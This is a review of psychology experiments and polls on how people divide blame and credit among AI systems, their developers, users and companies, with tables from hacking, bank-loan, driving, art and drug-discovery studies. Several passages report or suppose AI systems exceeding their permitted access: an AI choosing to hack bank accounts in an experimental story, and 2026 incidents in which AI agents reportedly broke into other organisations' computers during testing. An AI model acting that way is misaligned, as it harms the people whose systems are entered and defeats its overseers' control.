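Most of the clinical studies did not include the AI system among the parties participants could blame, so they cannot show whether people who blame an AI blame the humans around it less. Studies of hacking, hiring, bank loans and car crashes include the AI more often, but their results depend heavily on the answer format. A drop in blame for the humans is better evidence that blame shifted to the AI when participants rated each party separately than when they divided 100 points among the parties.

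### An AI with a name and a dog

Joo used both formats in early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. In the first of three online studies, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas, and divided up the responsibility. On average they assigned 40% to the programmer, 35% to the company, 17% to the government and 8% to the AI. People who saw more of a mind in the AI gave it a larger share and the company a smaller one, but this is a correlation, so seeing a mind may not have changed their judgment.

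Joo ran two experiments in which some participants read about a plain AI program and others about a humanlike one. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines, an AI that censored important news, or both. The vaccine story described the humanlike AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog and enjoyed hiking. Participants rated each party's fault from 1 to 7. In the other experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. They divided 100% of the responsibility among a list of parties that also included the team that managed the AI.

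| Party | Rating, plain AI | Rating, humanlike AI | Share, plain AI | Share, humanlike AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8% | 10.2% |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5% | 25.4% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5% | 23.2% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2% | 11.1% |
| AI management team | – | – | 31.0% | 30.1% |

The humanlike description increased blame for the AI in both experiments. Blame for the company fell only when participants had to divide a fixed total. When they rated each party separately, they blamed the company slightly more, but the difference was not significant.

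Even the fall in the company's share is weak evidence. Joo got a p value of .045 from a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only. The usual two-tailed test would give .09. Some of the fall would also be expected because the AI's share rose by 4.4 points. If the other four parties had given up those points in proportion to their shares, the company would have lost about 1.4 points. It lost 6.3, but with about 50 people in each group, chance could easily account for the rest.

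### People who think a machine can be at fault

In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 US participants to rate separately, from 0 to 6, how much blame an AI system, its developer and its user deserved. The user was the organisation that deployed the AI. One of the three studies was about hiring, and the other two were about a hospital emergency room.

In the hiring study, a company's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Depending on the version, the AI gave no reason, cited her lack of experience, or said it rejected her because she was a woman. The sexist reason increased blame for the developer and the company but not for the AI. In the hospital studies, an AI classed a patient as non-critical. The patient waited eight hours, then either saw a doctor and got medication or died. The death increased blame for all three parties, most of all for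 the hospital. This result supports the suspicion that people assigned little blame in the vaccine experiment partly because the harm was a passing fever.

Participants also explained their blame ratings for the AI in their own words. After adjusting for the other reasons people gave, those who said the AI was at fault gave it 1.8 points more blame than those who did not, gave the developer 0.3 points more, and gave the user about the same. People who rejected the idea of blaming a machine gave the AI 1.4 points less blame and the developer about 0.3 points less. Blame for the AI and blame for its developer therefore rose and fell together, whereas scapegoating the AI would have reduced blame for the developer as blame for the AI rose.

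That pattern could hide some displacement, because people who judge harshly tend to blame everyone. There was also a small trade-off in the hospital studies, where participants who mentioned the developer or the hospital when explaining their rating of the AI blamed the AI less and the hospital slightly more.

Lima and colleagues tried to test whether an AI's independence matters by telling some participants that the AI had learned without explicit rules from its developer. This barely changed how much control people thought the developer had, so the study could not test the prediction, drawn from the responsibility gap, that people blame programmers less when their system works more independently.

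### Adding a party to the story

Newer experiments describe AI systems that act by themselves. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, María Victoria Carro and David Lagnado used a story in which an AI hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' computer systems in 2026, so the story is now plausible.

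Participants in the UK and US rated each party's blame separately, from 0 to 100. The table gives the averages from three of the five studies, which had roughly 50 to 80 people for each version of the story.

| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | – |
| User asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | – |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 49 | 73 | – |
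| User orders the hack, developer ignored test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User asks for money, developer skimped on safety tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| User asks for money, AI described as two components | 28 | 70 and 79 | – |

Blame for the AI rose by 27 points when the AI, rather than the user, decided to commit the crime, but it did not rise further when the AI also chose the goal. The AI's independence seems to matter when it determines who made the bad decision. This may help explain why people in the vaccine experiment judged the AI about the same whether or not it had found the compound alone, since neither version involved a bad decision.

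When the story included a careless developer, blame for the user fell from 50 to 36, while blame for the AI fell from 74 to 68, a change that was not significant. Participants gave the developer 82 points, but blame for the user and the AI fell by only about 20 points combined, so most of the developer's blame was added to the total.

The fall in blame for the user should be interpreted with some caution. Carro and Lagnado compared groups from separate studies, and the result was only just significant (p = .044). The falls in blame for the user and the AI did not differ significantly. The stories also differed in other ways. In the version with a developer, the user went grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, which should have increased his blame, and the text no longer mentioned that he wanted the money for a political campaign. When the user had ordered the hack himself, adding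 a developer did not reduce his blame.

Another of their comparisons bears more directly on whether an AI reduces the blame people get. One version described the AI as two components, a language model that worked out the steps and a tool that carried them out. Each component got about as much blame as the whole AI had, and blame for the user fell from 50 to 28. The user had made the same vague request in both versions, and each party was rated separately, so blaming the components did not require blaming him less. This comparison is also between separate studies, but the difference is much larger (p < .001). Again, there was no such drop in blame for a user who had ordered the hack.

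So an AI can reduce blame for a person who had no bad intention, at least when the story describes in detail what the AI did. A newspaper article that described how each of several AI models helped to design a drug might reduce blame for the scientists in the same way, but nobody has tested this with a medicine.

### Ruling out the AI

Courts cannot order an AI system to compensate anyone, so Nguyen and colleagues studied whether learning that an AI cannot legally be at fault changes how much people blame it. They recruited 199 US adults with university degrees as mock jurors and first taught them that fault in law means a careless act without which a foreseeable harm would probably not have happened.

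Each juror judged two of four accidents, which involved a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. The jurors divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the deployer (the company that offered the AI to the public).

Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. One juror gave an AI 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave a smaller share to an AI that had leaked a manuscript, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Jurors blamed the AI more often when the deployer had also contributed to the harm. They gave the AI some of the fault in about 40% of answers on the manuscript, 37% on the deleted data and 16% on the fake kidnapping.

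The researchers then told the jurors that the AI was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had first divided the fault for the leaked manuscript in the same way, but each reassigned the AI's 15% differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Juror who gave the AI's share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
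| Juror who increased every share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Juror who shifted fault to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If an AI is like a company's employee or product, the deployer should take over the AI's whole share of the blame. But in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), at least part of that share went to the user or the victim. Many of these jurors had simply scaled up their earlier percentages. After allowing for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards the user or victim in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

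The shares had to add up to 100%, so somebody's share had to rise when the AI left the list. The rise therefore does not show that the presence of an AI had made jurors more lenient towards people. If researchers in other studies ask for percentages and leave out the AI, participants may give a doctor or patient some of the blame they would otherwise have given to the AI.

The jurors' answers also bear on the psychological theories. As the path model predicts, when one party had more of an obligation or capacity to prevent the harm than another, it usually got at least as much fault (84% of pairs). But parties that were equal in these respects got shares within ten points of each other in only 37% of pairs. How much of a mind jurors saw in AI was at most weakly correlated with how much they blamed it (about 0.1). This does not contradict Joo's experiments, because Nguyen and colleagues asked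 about the AI systems jurors used in daily life, whereas Joo changed how the story described the AI.

In the last part of the experiment, a calculator showed jurors how much money the victim would get. For some jurors, it used rules with fault thresholds, so a small change in fault could cost the victim everything or make one party liable for the whole payment. Only 10 of 258 answers under these rules crossed the relevant threshold, versus 3 of 131 in the comparison group. Most jurors did not adjust their view of who was at fault to change who would pay, which is another reason to ask about blame and penalties separately.

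### The weight-loss plan

The weight-loss case is the closest of the four to medicine. According to jurors' comments, a user got a diet plan from an AI and passed it on to a friend with kidney problems, who ignored the AI's advice to see a doctor. Only 9.5% of answers assigned any fault to the AI. After the researchers ruled out the AI, the victim's share of the fault averaged 64%.

Part of this result follows from the story, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had not contributed to the harm. Most jurors accordingly assigned the deployer no fault. But the researchers had expected jurors to assign the victim about half of the fault, and the jurors assigned the victim more.

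A medicine's leaflet also carries warnings, so people may blame a patient who ignores one, even if an AI helped to design the drug. The vaccine experiment could not detect this because the vaccine recipient was not on the list. But most recipients follow official advice, so people have less reason to blame them.

### Sharing a job with an AI

In the hacking story, participants knew who had decided to commit the crime, but after a real failure it is often unclear whether a person or an AI made the mistake. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in four experiments with 1,801 people.

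Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI system or a human colleague. An internal investigation found that the pair had made an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but participants did not learn which of them was at fault. They then used sliders to divide responsibility between the two teammates. In some versions, participants imagined being the employee.

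| Error | Whom participants judged | Employee's score with a colleague | Employee's score with an AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Discrimination | Themselves | 41 | 48 |
| Loans beyond clients' means | Themselves | 48 | 59 |
| Filing mistake | Another person | 54 | 65 |
| Discrimination | Another person | 55 | 64 |
| Discrimination (repeat) | Themselves | 45 | 56 |

The employee's score was always higher with an AI teammate than with a human one. The largest difference, 14 points, came from another version, in which the pair had falsified clients' financial information. But people did not always hold the employee more responsible than the AI. In the first row, participants gave themselves 48 points out of 100, which left the AI with slightly more than half.

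These results seem to conflict with the hacking experiments, in which people often blamed the AI more than the user. This is probably because readers of the hacking story were told that the AI chose the crime, while readers of the bank story weren't told who made the choice. Without that information, people may assume that the human had the final say.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy, meaning how free each teammate seemed to act. In one experiment, differences in perceived autonomy accounted statistically for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the employee's score rose. In another, the effect was not accounted for by how much of a mind participants saw in the teammate. That is evidence against the mind-perception theory, but the comparison is not entirely fair, because answers in the same format tend to agree more closely for that reason alone. Participants rated both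 autonomy and responsibility on sliders between the two teammates, but rated mind on a separate scale for one teammate.

The sliders also can't show whether participants assigned more total blame in more serious cases, because they recorded only how responsibility was divided. Participants divided it in much the same way for falsified records as for a filing mistake. In the hospital studies, where each party had its own rating, a patient's death increased blame.

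Participants also could not assign responsibility to the bank. In the clinical experiments, people held a hospital more responsible when an AI had acted alone, so given that option, some participants might have moved responsibility from both teammates to the bank. If readers learned from a report that "researchers working with AI" had missed a medicine's side effect, but not who had missed it, these results suggest that they would hold the researchers more responsible than they would hold scientists who had worked with a human partner.

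### When a person and a machine do the same thing

In research on cars, who gets more blame depends heavily on the comparison being made. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed human drivers more than their automated cars when both made mistakes. Work by Franklin and colleagues in 2021 and by Mei and colleagues in 2025 suggested instead that people blame the automated system more than the human.

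Nguyen and colleagues point out that these studies made different comparisons. In the 2020 study, the human and the machine drove as a team, so people may have blamed the human partly for failing to correct the machine, a failure that isn't possible for a human who drives alone. People may also expect an automated car to be safer than a human driver and judge its errors more harshly.

Carro and Lagnado compared humans and AIs more directly by swapping their roles in the hacking story. When a human asked an AI for money and the AI decided to hack the bank, the AI's blame averaged 74. A human who made the same decision after an AI asked for money averaged 94. For only asking for money, a human averaged 50 and an AI 26. People therefore blamed the AI at least 20 points less than a human for the same conduct. This agrees with the 2021 experiment on punishing machines, in which people held an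 AI or robot less responsible than a human who had done the same job.

Other results are mixed, and researchers sometimes summarise the same study differently. In 2021 Stuart and Kneer compared how much people blamed a human, a group and a robot. Carro and Lagnado say the robot got less blame in that study, while Nguyen and colleagues say all three got relatively similar amounts. The evidence does not support a general rule that people judge machines more harshly or more leniently than humans.

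### Whom the British public named

In August 2026, YouGov asked the British public about real incidents, after reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing. When asked who bore the most responsibility, 56% named the company that had built and deployed the AI. Another 14% named individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% did not know. The AI was not among the reported answers, so the poll does not show how many people would have blamed it.

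The government received much less blame here than in the vaccine experiment, where people blamed it about as much as the researchers. The answer format may account for some of the difference, because a party that nearly everyone considers the second most to blame can get almost no votes in a single-choice poll. The table shows this with invented ratings from 100 people.

| People | Company | Researchers | Government | Choice in a poll |
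| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 90 | 30 | 70 | Company |
| 30 | 40 | 90 | 70 | Researchers |
| 10 | 40 | 40 | 90 | Government |
| Average rating | 70 | 49 | 72 | |

Only 10% choose the government, yet it has the highest average rating.

Joo's studies illustrate how much the format can matter. The government got 17% when people divided 100% among the parties. When people instead rated each party separately and read about a plain AI, it got 5.0 out of 7, not far below the company's 5.6. If the ratings are counted from the bottom of the scale, the government's share of the total is about 27%. But the stories also differed. Half of those used for the ratings involved censorship of the news, which people readily associate with governments.

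Many of the people who named the company in the YouGov poll may have thought that the government also had some responsibility. In that poll, 61% supported stricter regulation of AI testing and 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage by their AI systems. Only 24% favoured self-regulation by the industry. Support for stricter rules suggests that people think the government has an obligation to prevent new incidents, though it doesn't show that they blame the government for past ones.

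The cases also differ. A government body has to approve a vaccine before the public can have it, whereas the AI incidents happened during companies' own tests, where the public would expect regulators to have less control. In the AI incidents, one company had built, deployed and failed to contain the system. In the vaccine story, the company had only developed the AI, and human researchers stood between its software and the patient. The poll also asked about real incidents in the news, whereas the vaccine story was invented.

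## Experiments on credit when AI contributes to a success

The experiments on hacking, bank loans and car crashes mostly concern blame. Research on credit has produced two findings that are easy to confuse, though either could be true without the other. The first is that an AI system gets more credit when things go well than blame when they go badly. The second is that people who use AI lose credit for good results but keep the blame for bad ones.

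### A car that warns its driver

*Intelligence brings responsibility* (Longin, Bahrami and Deroy, 2023) studied an AI that only gives warnings. The 746 participants read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, where an approaching car had the right of way. The driver's car had an AI assistant that could speak or make the steering wheel vibrate. The assistant was either on or off, and the cars either crashed or did not. Each participant read one version and rated how responsible the driver and the AI were on sliders from −100 to 100.

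| Difference in average responsibility | Crash | Crash avoided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driver, when the AI was on rather than off | −28 | −43 |
| AI, when it was on rather than off | +47 | +137 |
| AI compared with driver, AI on | −68 | +14 |

When the car's AI was on, participants held it 86 points more responsible for an avoided crash than for a crash. Their ratings of the driver's responsibility differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes. Yet participants described the AI as a tool, and whether it spoke or vibrated the steering wheel made no difference. The lack of difference fits poorly with mind perception theory, because a voice should suggest more of a mind than a vibrating wheel does.

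In a follow-up, 194 people read about a warning device without AI. They held the device no more responsible for a crash when it was on than when it was off, whereas in the earlier experiment, turning on the AI had increased its responsibility by 47 points. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share out responsibility only when AI is involved. The results for the driver support this less strongly. The driver's responsibility fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on and by 28 when the AI was on, a difference that chance could explain.

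The follow-up also had no version in which the driver avoided the crash, so it cannot show whether the credit–blame gap is specific to AI. People might have given the ordinary device plenty of credit too, just as they readily say that a smoke alarm saved a family.

Longin and colleagues suggest that the gap comes from an "other-serving bias", which researchers have found in judgments of human advisers. People see an adviser as more in control, and so more responsible, when the advice turns out well. They also suggest that people may set a higher standard for counting something as a moral agent when looking for someone to blame.

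A simpler explanation may be that the AI gave the same warning in both versions of the story. If so, it did its job even when the cars crashed, and there was little to blame it for. A fairer test would include an AI that gave a wrong warning or none.

The mildness of the fever explains the vaccine result better than a bias in favour of AI advisers, because it applies to the human researchers as well as the AI. A bias towards AI could not explain the result, since the researchers also got more credit than blame and the AI's gap was probably no larger than theirs. The car experiment, however, shows that an AI can have a gap between credit and blame even when the outcomes are well matched, since participants judged cases in which the same crash either happened or did not.

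People may judge anything under someone else's control this way. In experiments reported in *The Double Standard of Ownership*, participants were more willing to praise than to blame robots, pets and children, but gave the people in charge of them about as much praise as blame. This resembles the pattern for the AI and its driver. The paper considers whether surprise inflated the praise, since few people expect a dog to act heroically. Surprise could also have increased the credit given to an AI that found a vaccine in 2020, and would probably increase it less today.

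### Why users of AI might lose credit

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023) that credit and blame have different requirements. A person can deserve blame for harm they did not intend if they were reckless or negligent, but to deserve credit for something good, they must put in effort, show talent or make a sacrifice.

A language model removes much of the effort and skill from writing, but its user can still be careless. Someone who publishes a model's text without checking it therefore deserves blame if the text does harm, but little credit if it helps people. Porsdam Mann and colleagues call the result an "achievement gap", because many of the useful things that get made are not achievements anyone can claim.

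This differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, the worry that no one could fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine did. On the newer argument, someone often can be, because a person chose to use the output and could have checked it.

The argument applies only partly to medicines. Researchers who use AI to find a drug, like the Mprosevir team, still put in years of work, so they should lose less credit than someone who asks a chatbot for an essay. They also have a much stronger duty to check the product, so using AI should not spare them blame.

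### Testing the argument in four countries

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, tested these ideas with 1,802 people in the US, UK, China and Singapore. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions before collecting the data. Participants read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after quickly skimming it. Depending on the version, Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet, with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or with a personalized model that had also learned from Robin's earlier writing. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

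The table shows how the ratings changed compared with writing by hand. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalized model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalized model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| US | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using a standard model reduced the credit Robin received in all three countries but did not significantly reduce blame in any of them. In the UK, using either kind of model increased blame. In the US, blame was also higher with the standard model (p of about .04), but the difference was not significant after Earp and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons.

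Singapore is missing from the table because a programming error showed its no-AI group information about language models. The researchers could still compare the two kinds of model there, and Robin got 17.6 points more credit for using the personalized model than the standard one, the same as in the US. The difference was 14.3 points in the UK and 5.1 in China, where it was not significant. Chinese participants also blamed Robin slightly more for using the personalized model, but that difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for attitudes to technology and experience with AI.

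The difference between China and the US in the benefit of personalization is probably real, since chance would rarely produce one that large, but it may not be purely cultural. Earp and colleagues excluded nearly 30% of their UK and US participants, mostly for failing a comprehension check, but only about 10% of their Chinese participants. The remaining participants may therefore have differed between countries in how carefully they read.

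Some participants explained their ratings in terms of effort. One American wrote that "there was little thought or skill that originated from Robin" when Robin used a standard model. Others thought the personalized model's output was still Robin's own work. If people judge medicines in the same way, a company that trained a model on years of its own laboratory results might keep more of the credit than one that used a general-purpose model, but nobody has tested this.

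In every country and version, people gave Robin more blame than credit, the reverse of the vaccine result. This also happened when Robin wrote the post by hand, so AI did not cause it. Robin barely read the post before publishing it and so, like Knobe's chairman, did little to earn praise for the good outcome, whereas the vaccine's makers had worked towards a good outcome. Earp and colleagues also warn that the credit and blame scales may not be comparable.

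Robin lost credit by using AI, but the vaccine researchers did not detectably lose any when SAM found the compound. The answer format may explain the difference. Participants could rate only Robin, so they could recognise the model's contribution only by giving Robin less credit. In the vaccine experiment, SAM had its own slider. It may also matter that the researchers made the vaccine themselves, which took more skill than skimming a blog post.

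### An AI partner or a human one

How much credit people lose by using AI, if any, depends on what the AI's help is compared with. He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, asked 155 employees of a large technology company to imagine writing a document with help from either an AI or a colleague. Participants decided who should be an author for each kind of contribution. The researchers converted the answers to scores from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to 3 (the partner is the sole author), with 0 for equal authorship.

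| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes half the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Writes all the text when asked | 2.05 | 2.70 |
| Writes all the text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

For most contributions, the AI got less credit than a colleague who did the same thing. This is consistent with the experiment with Robin, because a writer who uses AI may get less credit than one who works alone but more than one who shares the work with another person. Nyilasy and colleagues found a similar pattern for responsibility, in that people held a bank employee more responsible for an error when the teammate was an AI.

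The differences for new ideas and for unrequested text were not significant. New ideas are the contribution most like a scientific discovery, so the penalty for being an AI may be smaller for them. Participants also gave the AI significantly more credit when it wrote a whole text on its own initiative than when they had asked for one. The vaccine experiment, in which SAM's independence varied much less, showed no such effect.

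These participants were not typical of the public. All of them had used generative AI, and nearly a third developed, designed or studied it for their jobs. They also divided credit between themselves and a partner, which gave them a reason to favour themselves.

### Describing the AI as an artist or a tool

In October 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait made with AI, for $432,500, against an estimate of about $10,000. A Paris collective called Obvious had selected, printed and marketed the portrait, which it apparently made with lightly adapted code that a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, had put online. Christie's nevertheless announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious received all the money.

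*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the way people describe an AI changes who gets the credit. In the first study, participants who saw the AI as more humanlike held it more responsible for the artwork. They also gave more responsibility to the technologist who created the learning algorithm and to the crowd whose pictures it had learned from. They did not give less to the artist who had trained and used it.

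In the second study, an experiment with about 320 people, some participants read that a human artist had used the AI as a tool, and others read that the AI was itself an artist. The work either sold at a prestigious auction house or broke copyright law and led to a fine, depending on the version.

| Party | Responsibility when the AI was an agent rather than a tool | Share of the award or fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
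| AI | Higher | Not asked |
| Artist who used the AI | Lower | Lower |
| Technologist who created the algorithm | Higher | Higher |

Participants had to divide a fixed $400,000 among the humans, but they appear to have rated each party's responsibility separately and still held the artist less responsible. The shift was similar for the sale and the fine. Under both descriptions, participants held the artist more responsible than any other human.

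The cause of the shift is unclear because the agent version both gave the AI humanlike qualities and described it as acting more independently. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two. The participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and answered before most people had used generative AI.

A headline that says an AI "designed" a vaccine resembles the agent version, while one that says scientists used machine learning to design it resembles the tool version. Either could describe the Cambridge coronavirus vaccine. If people judge medicines as they judged the portrait, readers of the first headline would give more credit to the AI and the people who built it, and less to the scientists who used it. They would shift blame the same way if the vaccine caused harm, so a company that advertised its AI as the inventor could receive more blame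 later.

This is an inference from art to medicine, and the credit given to the vaccine researchers stayed stable, which counts against part of it. However, the vaccine experiment varied what SAM did and never described SAM as a mere tool, so it did not test the effect of wording alone. Researchers could test that by giving everyone the same facts about a vaccine and changing only the headline.

### Recent evidence on scientific discoveries

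No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked laypeople how much credit an AI, its developers and human scientists deserve for a discovery. The closest evidence is on public support for research funding. *Public skepticism about the use of AI in scientific research*, a nationally representative survey of 1,465 people in the UK, found that 77% support public funding for scientific research, but only 42% do when generative AI is involved. The drop was largest among groups that included the scientifically literate, so a lack of scientific knowledge doesn't fully explain it.

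People may withhold money because they expect errors or think AI makes research cheap. Neither reason implies that they would deny scientists credit for a drug that worked, so asking people about a finished success could produce quite different answers.

*Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compares research proposals from human teams with proposals from humans working with AI. Human evaluators did not rate the AI-assisted ideas significantly higher, and AI involvement was only partly detectable. If the same is true of finished research, people will have to rely on what scientists disclose. Scientists who expect to lose credit, as Robin did, have a reason to disclose less.

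### When scientists think an AI deserves credit

Scientists have also proposed rules for how credit should work, though surveys of public opinion can't show whether these rules are right. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) bases credit on causal intellectual contribution, regardless of who writes the paper. King worked on Adam, a robot that formed and tested hypotheses about yeast. He would give an AI substantial credit if there is evidence that it generated the essential new hypothesis, designed the decisive experiment or proof, and produced the central interpretation, and if the discovery would probably not have happened without its contribution.

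King's rule is so demanding that the model would probably not earn substantial credit for Mprosevir. People had already chosen the target, and without the model, chemists would probably have found the same molecule later by testing every candidate.

Participants in the vaccine experiment were far more generous, rating SAM only slightly below the researchers. But the story did not say whether the researchers could have found the compound without SAM, so participants could not apply King's standard, and their ratings do not show that the public would reject it. King wants scientists to keep a detailed record of prompts, intermediate hypotheses and human interventions so that this information is available.

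A similar standard can give the human more credit. In *Physics Is All You Need?* (2026), a case study of scientific software, an AI agent did most of the coding and debugging while a physicist made three decisive interventions. The paper measures contributions by how hard they would be to replace, not by the amount of work, so it leaves authorship with the physicist. For this to change, it argues, an AI must be able to question whether the whole approach is right and defend its answers.

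Most journals do not accept AI systems as authors, because an author must be accountable for the work. King would keep people accountable and add a statement of what the machine contributed. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) similarly proposes recording how much AI was involved at each stage of a project, and how independently it worked, without making it an author. Both proposals would formalize a credit–blame gap in scientific publishing, because an AI could get formal credit for a discovery while humans remained responsible for its mistakes.

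Scientists also use credit differently from the public. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) says that researchers rely on credit to get jobs, promotions and grants, and predicts that the wider world will not care which researchers had hoped to make a discovery themselves. A patient cured by an AI-designed drug can praise the AI, the chemists and the company without giving any of them less credit, but a hiring committee with one job to offer has to decide whose work it was.
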